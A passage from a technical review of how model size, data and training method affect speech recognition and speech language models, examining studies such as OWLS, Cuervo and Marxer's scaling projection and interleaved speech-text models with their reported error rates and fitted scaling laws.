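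One possible reason is that most of the training audio came from public Facebook videos transcribed by a 1-billion-parameter recogniser, so a 10-billion-parameter model trained on those transcripts also learns some of their mistakes. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, but they found that careful selection of the audio mattered more than its quantity. When they cut 3.2 million hours to 1.3 million by keeping clips with rare words and removing those that looked too easy or too noisy, the overall error rate fell slightly, and the rate on rare words fell by 4% to 6%.

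### Seven sizes trained on the same data

*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment on model size in speech recognition. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, trained seven Whisper-style models, also called OWLS, with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 18 billion parameters. All seven used the same 180,000 hours of public speech in 150 languages, the same number of training steps and the same settings, so compute rose with model size while the data stayed fixed.

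The models differ in shape as well as size. The 1-billion model has 32 layers in each stack, each 1,024 numbers wide, while the 2-billion model has 16 layers of twice that width. Moving from the first to the second helped little in several languages with plenty of data. The error rate for English fell from 9.7% to 9.5%, and for Russian it rose from 17.5% to 18.5%. The change in shape might be the reason, but no two models in the family have the same size and different shapes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shape from that of size.

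The preprint of February 2025 lists error rates for the 102 languages of the Fleurs test set. These six show how much the languages differ (WER in per cent):

| Language | Hours of training audio | 0.25B | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 18B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73,000 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Czech | 117 | 81.7 | 50.4 | 39.7 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 36.1 |
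| Georgian | 90 | 130.9 | 117.1 | 106.3 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Arabic | 75 | 107.5 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 72.1 |
| Irish | 15 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 33.3 |
| Afrikaans | 5.5 | 86.6 | 102.3 | 95.7 | 133.7 | 92.3 | 152.2 | 92.3 |

Most languages, like English and Georgian, improve at nearly every step up in size. Arabic stops improving at 2 billion parameters. Afrikaans, which has the least audio of the six, shows no trend. The sudden fall for Irish at 18 billion is so unlike the earlier steps that it may be a mistake in the table.

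On average the gains are large. For the 50 languages with the least training data, the mean error rate fell from 59% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 9 billion. Across six English test sets, from audiobooks to meetings and financial calls, the mean word error rate fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion to 6.3% at 9 billion. Chen and colleagues report an 11.3% relative improvement from 2 billion to 9 billion, which implies a word error rate of about 7.1% at 2 billion. About 5.0 of the 5.8 points of improvement in English therefore came from the first eightfold increase in size.

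The gains were less reliable in the last doubling, from 9 billion to 18 billion parameters. In the preprint's tables, recognition improved in 76 of the 102 languages, stayed the same in one and got worse in 25, including Czech, Welsh, Danish and Vietnamese. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write in the published paper's abstract that scaling can improve recognition "across the board". The largest model may have had too little data for its size, as the experiments at Facebook suggest, or the settings chosen once for all seven models may not have suited it.

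#### A power law for word errors

Chen and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the error rate itself:

WER = β × *N*^α

*OWLS* estimates β and α separately for each language, and α is negative because errors fall as *N* grows. The fits had an *R*² of about 0.95, so the curve accounts for about 95% of the variation in error rate between the model sizes. The paper's lay summary concludes that one can estimate a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones.

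Unlike the law for loss that Cuervo and Marxer used, this formula has no floor, so it implies that every doubling of size removes the same percentage of the remaining errors. The English row does not fit this. The fourfold step from 0.25 billion to 1 billion removed 42% of the errors, while the eighteenfold step from 1 billion to 18 billion, which is more than twice as many doublings, removed 21%. A curve fitted only to the smaller models would therefore have predicted too much improvement for English and too little for Georgian, where most of the improvement came after 1 billion.

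The amount of training data predicts much less in OWLS. When Chen and colleagues compared languages at one model size, hours of audio explained only about half of the variation in error rate. Spanish and Italian, whose spelling follows pronunciation closely, reached lower error rates than English or French would with the same amount of data. For Whisper, Radford and colleagues had found a tighter relation between data and error rate across languages, with an *R*² of 0.83 and an error rate that halved for every sixteenfold increase in data. That rule would predict error rates in OWLS poorly.

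#### What the tests have in common with the training data

These results are not zero-shot in the sense that Whisper's are. Chen and colleagues list Fleurs and all six of their English test collections among the sources of their training audio. The test recordings were not in the training set, but they had the same kinds of speaker, microphone and transcript. OWLS therefore shows how size affects performance on a task when the model has been trained on very similar material. This is only indirect evidence for premise 1, which concerns tasks without training.

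#### Translation

Translation improved more. When translating English into 15 other languages, the smallest OWLS model scored below 5 BLEU on nine, a level Chen and colleagues describe as unintelligible. The 9-billion-parameter model scored above 15 on twelve. The English-to-German score rose from 16.6 at 1 billion parameters to 28.9 at 9 billion.

In the other direction, into English, four of five languages improved in the same way, but Japanese hardly improved. The training set contained one hour of Japanese speech with English translations. It also contained 18,900 hours of Japanese speech with Japanese transcripts, and the models translated other languages into English well, but none of the seven combined the two skills as a large model might have been expected to. This is a rare direct measurement of a weakness that a 72-fold increase in size did not fix.

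#### More data at a fixed size

Chen and colleagues also trained six versions of the 1-billion-parameter model on between 11,250 and 360,000 hours of audio. The sets below 180,000 hours were random samples of the 180,000-hour set, and over this range many languages stopped improving early. Some got worse, such as Cantonese, whose decline they attribute to interference from the much larger amount of Mandarin. The last 180,000 hours came from a different source, YouTube, and brought large improvements for Korean, Polish and Dutch, which had been flat since 22,500 hours.

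They conclude that variety matters more than quantity. The Polish and Dutch results support this. An eightfold increase in data from the old sources had not helped, but adding YouTube did, even though it raised Polish audio only from 300 to 765 hours and Dutch from 1,700 to about 2,900. Korean is weaker evidence because its data grew almost twelvefold, from 1,000 to nearly 11,900 hours, so quantity could explain the gain.

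### Speech that the models had no training for

Four of the OWLS tests cover data or tasks that the models were not trained on. Chen and colleagues call several of the results emergent, meaning that larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack.

#### Two languages in one sentence

The first test used sentences that mix English with one of 12 other languages. Researchers took sentences from Fleurs, replaced random words with English ones from a dictionary, and asked bilingual volunteers to read the results aloud. Larger models made clearly fewer character errors on some mixtures, such as Portuguese-English, but no fewer on Chinese-English. Most of the gains were in languages that share the Latin alphabet with English. Because the sentences are artificial, the scores may not carry over to natural bilingual speech. Peng and colleagues had found, however, that larger Whisper models did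 better on natural Mandarin-English speech once the prompt named both languages.

#### Hints about rare words

The second test gave the model a list of rare words that might occur in the recording, mixed with others that did not. On the harder half of LibriSpeech, the results were:

| Parameters | WER without list (%) | WER with list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25B | 9.62 | 98.88 |
| 0.5B | 6.61 | 6.09 |
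| 1B | 5.59 | 5.19 |
| 2B | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 4B | 4.65 | 5.13 |
| 9B | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The smallest model often produced no text. The ability seems to have a threshold, since it was absent at 0.25 billion parameters and present at 0.5 billion. Beyond that point, size did not make the models better at using the hints. The 2-billion model gained most from them, the 4-billion model did worse with them, and the 9-billion model barely changed. In tests by Peng and colleagues, hints also hurt the larger multilingual Whisper models while helping the smaller ones.

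#### A language with no training data

For the third test Chen and colleagues used Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru that none of the training sources contained. They ran the models with no help, and then with one, two or three transcribed Quechua recordings placed before the one to be transcribed. To choose these examples, a program searched 150 recordings for those whose encoder output was closest to that of the test recording. The character error rates in per cent were:

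| Parameters | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25B | 36.9 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.5B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| 1B | 41.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| 2B | 47.3 | 35.1 | 31.9 | 33.2 |
| 4B | 40.4 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| 9B | 38.3 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| 18B | 41.3 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The first column gives the zero-shot results, where the smallest model has the lowest error rate. The rate rises to 53.3% for the next size up, then falls to 41.8% for the one after that. Across the 72-fold range of sizes, there is no trend to extrapolate.

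With examples, the two largest models end up with the lowest error rates, and only they still improve when a third is added. They do not gain the most from examples, though. The 0.5-billion model improves by 19.4 points with three examples and the 18-billion model by 13.2, mainly because the smaller one starts from a much worse score. The 9-billion model also beats the 18-billion one in every column. The test is small and covers only one language, but in it the larger OWLS models were better at learning from a few examples and no better at transcribing an unknown language without them. The label "zero-shot" often covers both abilities.

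#### Plausible mishearings

The last test measured mondegreens, which are mishearings that make sense, such as "José, can you see" for "O say can you see". Chen and colleagues gave the models recordings in Thai, Afrikaans and Vietnamese with the control token for English, so that they would try to write English. For one Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City, the 0.25-billion-parameter model wrote "Alabarkers fan diva" and the 9-billion-parameter model wrote "All the birds catch the worm".

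A separate text model then computed the perplexity of each output, a measure of how surprising a text is, which is lower for natural English. Thirteen volunteers also rated how coherent the outputs were, from 1 to 5:

| Measure | 0.25B | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 18B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,338 | 728 | 559 | 491 | 436 | 372 | 429 |
| Mean rating | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

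Chen and colleagues report that perplexity improves consistently with size, which is true up to 9 billion parameters. The human ratings follow size less consistently, and the 0.5-billion model is rated higher than the next three sizes up. Chen and colleagues also used the volunteers' ratings to choose the test sentences, dropping every recording whose average rating across the models was below 3.

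It is also debatable whether this is an improvement, because all of these outputs are wrong and readers are less likely to notice an error in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one. Increasing the models' size improved their English but not their ability to recognise that the speaker was using another language.

#### What size improves in a transcript

Another experiment suggests why the results of these tests differ so much. Japanese and Chinese have many ways to write the same sound. The Japanese word "hashi", for example, can be written in either of two phonetic scripts or as the character for "bridge". Chen and colleagues scored the models twice, once on the exact characters and once after converting everything to a single script, so that only the sounds counted. The small models were already good at the sounds, and larger ones were hardly better. The score on exact characters kept improving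 with size, most of all for Mandarin as written in Taiwan, where the character error rate fell from 50.2% for the smallest model to 18.7% for the largest.

So in these languages the extra parameters went mostly into knowledge of the written language. Such knowledge would be of little use for Quechua, which the models had never seen written down, until they were given examples. This reading fits the table above, although Chen and colleagues did not test it. Radford and colleagues saw a related pattern in Whisper, whose larger versions confused similar-sounding words less often but still got stuck in loops, skipped the first or last words of a segment, or produced text unrelated to the recording.

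### New kinds of speech and new languages in other families

The Facebook recognisers also faced speech unlike their training data. One test set contained recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke. Another contained calls in which companies discuss their earnings. The third contained whole videos, which had been in the training data, but cut into ten-second pieces. Without any further training, the word error rates in per cent were:

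| Test | 100M | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech of people with aphasia | 30.3 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| Earnings calls | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Videos under 45 seconds | 13.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Videos over 45 seconds | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

The 1-billion model outperforms the 100-million one on all four tests, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The 10-billion model does better than the 1-billion one on two tests and worse on the other two, and on long videos it is the worst of the three. Xiao and colleagues attribute that result to the length of the training clips. On the earnings calls, about a quarter of the errors were "uh" and "um", which the models transcribed but the reference transcripts omitted. Increasing model size would not remove those errors, because the model has no information about which convention a new dataset follows.

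The 100-million-parameter model's error rate on aphasic speech fell from 30.3% to 16.4% after Xiao and colleagues trained it a little further on such recordings. Without that training, a hundredfold increase in size changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points.

Meta's Omnilingual ASR project has a newer family of models, with encoders of about 0.3, 1, 3 and 6.5 billion parameters, but it is a poor test of premise 2. In the versions that can take examples, Keren and colleagues attached the same 1.2-billion-parameter decoder to every encoder, so the largest complete model is only about five times the size of the smallest, although its encoder is twenty times as large. They also used bigger batches of audio for the bigger encoders. Over a million training steps, the smallest encoder processed about 6 million hours and the largest 17.6 million, so a difference in performance between them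 could come from either size or amount of training.

The project does show how much a change in training can help with unseen languages. Keren and colleagues trained one version, across hundreds of languages, on prompts containing several transcribed examples in the same language as the recording, so that it learned to use them. This version had a character error rate of 14.4% on withheld languages, about half the rate of the models without examples. Chen and colleagues gave their OWLS models no such training, and the best result on Quechua was 27.4%. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the languages and recordings differ, but within each model family the examples made a bigger difference than the last doubling of size.

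### Small recognisers against large ones

Premise 3 says that the trend holds in other families, and on trained tasks it mostly does. A forecaster might want more than that, namely a single curve on which any recogniser could be placed according to its size. Chen and colleagues' comparison with two other recognisers shows how far apart the curves of different families can be. Canary is a smaller recogniser trained on four European languages, and "18B v2" is the largest OWLS model trained on 360,000 hours instead of 180,000. The scores are error rates in per cent:

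| Language | Canary | Whisper large-v3 (1.55B) | OWLS 1B | OWLS 9B | OWLS 18B | OWLS 18B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | – | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| English | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | – | 15.1 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Korean | – | 13.4 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

Canary makes a quarter fewer errors in English than the 18-billion-parameter model. Whisper large-v3 ties with that model in English and beats it in Korean with less than a tenth of the parameters, even though OWLS had trained on recordings from the collection used in the Korean test. In Japanese, the 1-billion-parameter OWLS model makes about half as many errors as Whisper, having trained on 15,000 hours of audio from the collection used in the test. The choice of training data explains these gaps much better than parameter count does. The research institute Ai2 likewise credits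 the competitive zero-shot scores of its open OLMoASR recognisers to a three-million-hour pool of audio and careful selection from it.

The largest model in a family is not always the best one to build. Chen and colleagues tracked the error rate during training on English, Spanish and Turkish, and found that smaller models reached a given error rate with much less compute. In their ICML slides, they give 1 billion to 2 billion parameters as the most efficient range. Large models do better when models are compared at equal inference compute. A small model can use the extra compute for beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts instead of only the most likely one. With ten candidates, the 0.25-billion model still had a WER of 8.3% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, against 4.5% for the 9-billion model with one. The 4-billion model with two candidates also scored 4.5%, so going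 from 4 billion to 9 billion parameters gave no improvement at equal inference compute.

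## Language models trained on speech, and how the training method changes the gain from size

Whisper and OWLS learned from transcripts, whereas speech language models in their original form learn only from audio. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to these models and tested them on abilities they were not trained for. In 2024, two of these researchers also published a projection of the compute the models would need to match text models. Other groups have since changed the training method, and their results can be used to check the projection.

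### From sound to a test score

A text model predicts tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but speech has no ready-made vocabulary. Cuervo and Marxer made one with HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled audio, which turns a recording into 25 lists of numbers per second. They used a clustering program to sort these lists into 500 groups, then replaced each list with its group's number, so a spoken sentence becomes a string such as 212, 47, 47, 391. These units mostly record which sounds a person makes and little about the voice. The language model trains on these strings and can take in about a dozen spoken sentences at once.

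Cuervo and Marxer tested their models in three ways without any further training. In the first test, the model chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical spoken sentence. The other two used 4,000 five-sentence stories, each with a right and a wrong last sentence. In the story test, the wrong ending fits the topic but makes no sense. For instance, if a man leaves his umbrella at home and it starts to rain, he might arrive dry. In the easier topic test, the wrong ending comes from a different story, so the model only has to detect a change of subject. People score 79.9% on the story test and 90.2% on the topic test.

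### A projection from models of up to 823 million parameters

Cuervo and Marxer trained models of five sizes on 2 to 100 tokens per parameter. Their best model, with 823 million parameters, was trained on 82 billion tokens, about seven and a half passes through the speech collection. It beat a speech-only model with 7 billion parameters on all three tests. They attribute this to their training data, which included 72,000 hours of simple children's stories read by a synthetic voice.

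Until the scores begin to level off, they rise as a power of training compute:

score = constant × *C*^γ

The exponent γ measures how quickly an ability grows. Cuervo and Marxer estimated it for their own models and for Pythia, a family of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters that took the same tests in writing. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

| Test | γ, text | γ, speech | Rise in score from 10 times the compute, text | Same, speech |
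|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 16% | 5% |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | 9% | 6% |
| Story | 0.046 | 0.017 | 11% | 4% |

They conclude from these figures that the abilities of speech models grow "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" than those of text models. The number comes from the grammar row, where 0.066 divided by 0.021 is 3.14. Ten times the compute improves a text model's grammar score by 16%, and a speech model needs 10^3.14, or about 1,400, times the compute for the same gain.

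The factor of 10^3.14 applies only to a tenfold increase in compute, though Cuervo and Marxer present it as if it applied to any increase. When a text model's compute grows by a factor *k*, the speech model's must grow by *k*^3.14 to improve as much. Doubling the text model's compute requires about 9 times as much for the speech model, and a hundredfold increase requires almost 2 million times as much. For a tenfold increase, the factors on the other two tests are about 36 and 500.

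The exponents also describe only how steep the two curves are, and the cost of catching up depends on where each curve starts. Cuervo and Marxer estimate that a speech-only model would need up to a thousand times as much compute as a text model of equal ability. A rough check can start from their best model, which used about 4 × 10^20 operations, and follow the speech exponents up to the scores of the largest Pythia model, which used about 1.2 × 10^22:

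| Test | Best speech model | Largest Pythia | Compute for speech to catch up, as a multiple of Pythia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.0 | 97.5 | about 250 |
| Grammar | 61.3 | 80.0 | about 10,000 |
| Story | 56.7 | 76.2 | about 1 million |

Only the topic test falls within the stated thousandfold limit. The multiples are also very sensitive to small measurement errors. With an exponent of 0.017, one extra percentage point on the story test requires 2.8 times the compute. For grammar, the loss formula would allocate the required compute to a model with about 330 billion parameters trained on 66 trillion tokens. That is roughly a billion hours of speech, while the paper's collection holds 160,000 hours.

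Cuervo and Marxer call any such extrapolation optimistic, because scores improve more slowly as they approach their maximum and because the Pythia models probably trained for longer than was efficient, which makes text models look worse than they are. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* argues that Cuervo and Marxer may instead have overestimated the compute needed, because they used the same training settings at every compute budget, which tends to limit the performance of larger models.

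The close link they found between loss and ability did not hold when they changed the units. They merged frequent sequences of units into longer ones, which shortened the training data from 10.89 billion tokens to 6.31 billion. The loss improved with compute at least as well as before, but the test scores improved more slowly, and the story score did not seem to improve at all.

### Starting from a text model

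Cuervo and Marxer thought that training on text as well as speech would probably be a better way to build strong speech models. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) measured how that approach scales in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*. They continued training Qwen2.5 text models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of text, speech units and interleaved sequences, which switch between the two forms within a sentence. For example, "The train" may appear as text, "was late" as speech units and "again" as text.

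Their largest run used the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 billion tokens. The table sets it beside Cuervo and Marxer's best model, the largest text model in the comparison, and TWIST, a 2023 model that also started from a text model but then trained on speech alone:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Grammar | Topic | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer, speech only | 823 million | 82 billion | 61.3 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
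| TWIST, text model continued on speech | 13 billion | 36 billion | 59.2 | 76.4 | 55.4 |
| Maimon and colleagues, interleaved | 7 billion | 15 billion | 59.8 | 88.3 | 66.7 |
| Pythia, text | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 80.0 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

The interleaved model closed about half of the gap to Pythia on stories. On the speech-only curve, a score of 66.7% would have taken about 14,000 times the compute of Cuervo and Marxer's best model, while the interleaved run used only 1.7 times that model's compute. But the interleaved model scored slightly lower than Cuervo and Marxer's on grammar, and in smaller tests Maimon and colleagues found that training without interleaving gave better grammar scores.

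The comparison of compute leaves out the training of the text model. Maimon and colleagues justify this by pointing out that anyone can download such models. A forecast of total compute has to include it, however. Training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens took about 18 times as much compute as the whole interleaved run.

The story score also depends on the voice. Cuervo and Marxer, like Maimon and colleagues, used the same synthetic speaker for the training stories and the test stories. When Maimon and colleagues recorded the test again with four other voices, their model's score fell from 66.7% to 60.3%. SpiRit-LM, an earlier interleaved model with 7 billion parameters and eleven times the compute, scored 61.0% on the original recordings and 62.8% on the new ones.

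Maimon and colleagues fitted curves to the best model at each compute budget and found that scores rose faster with compute than in speech-only models. The published scores show the higher starting level more clearly than the steeper slope. With 3.4 times the compute, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 58.7% to 60.3% on stories in the four new voices. That is an exponent of about 0.022, compared with 0.017 for speech alone and 0.046 for text. Two runs at one size are weak evidence about a slope, but they give no reason to expect speech to catch up with text quickly.

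Cuervo and Marxer's 2024 projection was out of date within a year as a forecast of how well speech models would handle stories. It was not wrong about the models it described, because it assumed the methods of the time and training on speech alone, and nobody has trained such a model with anywhere near the projected compute. The conditional forecast for grammar still looks reasonable, since none of the speech models that Maimon and colleagues list scores above 64%.

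#### What the text model contributes

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) investigated why a text model helps with speech. Normally, only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next token, but they applied the same conversion to every layer's output. In a 3-billion-parameter interleaved model, the first layers favoured speech units, most of the middle layers favoured text tokens, and the last few favoured speech units again. For 62% of spoken words, the written word was among the ten most probable text tokens at some layer, although the model was not trained to transcribe.

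Sternberg and colleagues then trained versions of the model without parts of the recipe. When training started from a text model and a third of the data was interleaved, the method found 49% of the words. It found 4% without interleaved data, and 2% with interleaved data but a random starting point. Models in which it found more words also tended to do better on spoken facts, such as whether a banana is yellow or red (rank correlation 0.70). The link may not be causal, because they did not change the hidden transcription directly to see whether the knowledge changed with it. If it is causal, an interleaved model handles speech largely by using what its parameters had already learned to do for text, and a larger model helps partly because it is a better text model.

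### How the choice of units changes the gain

The units themselves also affect how much a model gains from size. Lu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer*, worked on the problem that a second of speech takes up many more tokens than the words spoken in it. A small network in front of their model combines each run of about four speech tokens into one patch, the main network predicts patches, and another small network turns the patches back into tokens. They trained models from scratch on text and interleaved data, and increased the data in proportion to size. The test was a spoken version of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings and guessing is right 25% of the time:

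| Test and method | 420 million | 1.8 billion | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, single tokens | 28.4 | 35.3 | 6.9 |
| Speech, patches | 29.2 | 39.0 | 9.8 |
| Text, single tokens | 31.1 | 45.7 | 14.6 |
| Text, patches | 31.6 | 46.3 | 14.7 |

The same increase in size raised scores by 6.9 points with single tokens and 9.8 with patches, so a forecast based on the single-token gain would have been too low for the patched models. Lu and colleagues also report that patches made no significant difference on tests with very short recordings, such as the grammar pairs. Like Cuervo and Marxer, they found that merging tokens into larger vocabulary items did not help.

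Manakul and colleagues instead used more tokens per second. Their units come from Mimi, a program that compresses audio into eight parallel streams of codes, 100 tokens per second in total. The first stream mostly captures what a person says, and the others capture how it sounds, so a model trained on all of them can reproduce a voice. With the same amount of compute, however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on all eight streams scored 50.9% on the grammar pairs, while one trained on the first stream alone scored 58.6%. Part of the difference must come from the amount of speech each model heard, because the same number of tokens covers eight times as many hours when there is only one stream.

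The change of units cost 7.7 points, more than three times what the final family of four models gained on the same test from a thirtyfold increase in size. Other abilities in that family grew at very different rates:

| Parameters | Real or invented spoken word | Sound of speech | Endings in written text | Word errors when reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 56.3 | 70.0 | 28.7 | 11.2 |
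| 600 million | 58.9 | 70.1 | 35.8 | 7.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 60.6 | 70.6 | 44.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 61.8 | 70.4 | 52.6 | 6.1 |

The first three columns are accuracies in per cent, and the last is an error rate. "Sound of speech" is a test of acoustic knowledge, and model size made no difference to its score. Manakul and colleagues suspect that the units or the recording quality limit that score. The largest gain, nearly 24 points, was on the written HellaSwag test, although only 5% of the training mixture was pure text.

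Before training these four models, Manakul and colleagues trained 64 smaller-budget models and fitted lines relating each score to the loss. The lines largely held when extrapolated to the four final models, but the misses were systematic. Transcription was worse than predicted at every size, and scores on endings in written text were far better than predicted.

Starting from a text model did not help on every test. Manakul and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model both from random values and from a Qwen3 text model. After 500 billion tokens, the version that started from random values had a word error rate of 7.0% in transcription, against 17.3% for the version that started from the text model. The two scored about the same on spoken words and on the sound of speech, and the text-based version scored higher on endings in written text, at 47.1% against 44.5%. Manakul and colleagues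 therefore recommend starting from scratch, whereas Maimon and colleagues recommend always starting from a good text model. Their advice differs because Manakul and colleagues wanted a model that also transcribes and speaks, while Maimon and colleagues wanted one that follows a story.

### How to divide compute between size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal split is the combination with the lowest loss. It follows from the formula with separate terms for size and data, if *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* stays fixed. Increasing *N* shrinks the size term *A* / *N*^α but raises the data term *B* / *D*^β, because fewer tokens are left. The loss is lowest when

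α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β

With Cuervo and Marxer's constants and a budget of 2 × 10^20 operations, the best model has 463 million parameters and is trained on 72 billion tokens. The size term is 0.095 and the data term is 0.099. The best size grows with the budget *C* as *C*^(β/(α+β)), which is *C*^0.49 for their models, so a tenfold budget should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much data.

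Manakul and colleagues found the best split of compute between model size and data by experiment. At each of seven compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and gave the larger ones fewer tokens. Small models could not make full use of the data and large models saw too little of it, so the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The best size grew with compute *C* as *C*^0.367 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.579. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has 2.3 times the parameters and is trained on 3.8 times the tokens. The product is 8.8 rather than 10 because they fitted the two exponents separately. They interpret the faster growth in data as a sign that each audio token carries little information.

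The published results give very different answers for the same budget of 2 × 10^20 operations. The figures for Manakul and colleagues and for the diffusion models are worked out from their fitted formulas:

| Study | What the model learns from | Best size | Tokens or frames | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* | Spectrogram frames, 80 per second | 0.32 billion | 104 billion | 324 |
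| Cuervo and Marxer | Speech units, up to 25 per second | 0.46 billion | 72 billion | 155 |
| Manakul and colleagues | Speech and text, 100 audio tokens per second | 1.5 billion | 23 billion | 15 |
| Maimon and colleagues | Speech and text, starting from a text model | 7 billion | 4.2 billion | 0.6 |

The best size differs by a factor of more than twenty. The 7 billion in the last row is the largest size Maimon and colleagues tried, so the true best size could be larger. At budgets of 5 × 10^18 and below, the smallest model did best on their topic test.

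This is a problem for premise 5, that the sizes of future models can be predicted. Even a forecaster who knew a company's exact compute budget would need to know its training method to work out the model's size. Developers also deliberately depart from the optimal size, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Manakul and colleagues trained their 135-million-parameter model on about 940 times the optimal number of tokens, and their 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 times the optimal number.

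### Speech without units

Apple's *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* studies models that work on spectrograms, because cutting speech into units may throw away useful information. During training, a model receives ten seconds of speech and a noisy version of the next thirty, and learns to remove the noise. To generate speech, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The models range from about 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters, and the training compute from 10^18 to 10^21 operations. The study trained each combination of size and compute at least three times, drawing on 7 million hours of mostly English conversation.

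Such a model needs a great deal of computation to give the probability of a given sentence, which rules out the grammar and story pairs. The team instead measured how much the frequencies of short sequences of speech sounds differ between generated and real speech. The difference followed a scaling law. For sequences of five sounds, the law's predictions were off by about 1% on runs not used in the fit. This measure shows whether a model produces plausible strings of sounds but not whether its sentences mean anything, so it cannot be used to place these models on Cuervo and Marxer's curves.

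The team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on tens of millions of hours of speech. Its loss was 0.0047, compared with 0.0061 for the best earlier run. This was below the minimum of 0.0055 estimated from the scaling law because the new model had a different design, which took in five minutes of context, partly through the frozen encoder of Whisper large-v3. The estimated minimum therefore applied to the first design, not to speech in general. Because the design changed along with the size, the 16-billion model can't be used to measure the effect of size alone.

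The generated speech was emotional, multilingual and had several speakers, but it still could not stay coherent for long. The team estimates that current speech-only models have the linguistic ability of a three- or four-year-old child. They conclude that scaling these models further is impractical with today's compute and speech data without a better representation of speech, a better type of model, or added text. This supports Cuervo and Marxer's pessimism about speech alone, using a different method and a much larger model, but it does not confirm any of their exponents.

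### Audio chat models built on text models

Most audio chat models are built on a full text model. Manakul and colleagues, for example, describe Qwen3-Omni as a finished text model with separate audio modules attached. Most of the parameters in such a system belong to the text model.

There are practical reasons for this design. Lu and colleagues had 1.8 trillion tokens of text but fewer than 14 billion tokens of speech, and their larger runs had gone through the speech about six times. Models also learn facts more slowly from speech, because the same words are spread over more data. The Apple diffusion team estimates that one second of conversation contains about four text tokens' worth of words, which their own models have to learn from 80 frames. In Manakul and colleagues' experiments, a model trained from scratch never caught up with the text-based one in knowledge of written language,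 even after 500 billion tokens.

Maimon and colleagues give results for three sizes of one such family, all with the same compute for speech training. The spoken tests use the four new voices, and the second column is the text model's score on the written story test before it had any contact with speech:

| Text model | Story, written, before speech training | Story, spoken | Topic, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
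| 1.5 billion | 71.8 | 55.8 | 83.9 |
| 3 billion | 73.9 | 57.0 | 85.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.1 | 58.7 | 87.7 |

The spoken scores rise with size, as premise 1 requires, even though the largest model processed only about a fifth as many tokens as the smallest. The largest model scored 2.9 points higher than the smallest on the spoken stories. Before speech training, the text models already differed by 3.3 points on the written version, so the gain from size may come largely from the text models. The models also lost some of their skill with text during speech training. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% on the written stories and the 7-billion-parameter model 72.9%.

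Size predicts speech performance much less well across model families than within one. Maimon and colleagues gave text models from seven families the same speech training, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat three models with 1.3 to 1.7 billion parameters. Text ability did not reliably predict the results either. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, beats Qwen2.5-1.5B on standard text tests but lost to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after speech training.

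*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept model size fixed at 3.8 billion parameters, about 3 billion from an already trained text model, and changed the training data. The models were tested on spoken questions with four possible answers. Switching between speech and text about every 5 seconds instead of every 19 raised the average score from 37.6% to 40.7%. Replacing a third of the web audio with synthetic spoken questions and answers raised it to 47.9%. Almost all of the second gain came from one of the three question sets, where accuracy rose from 47.3% to 66.3%, so the models may have benefited more from practice with the question format than from new knowledge. The final model beat models up to three times its size by 10.2 percentage points, so ranking them by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

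## Gradual improvement, sudden jumps and what averages hide

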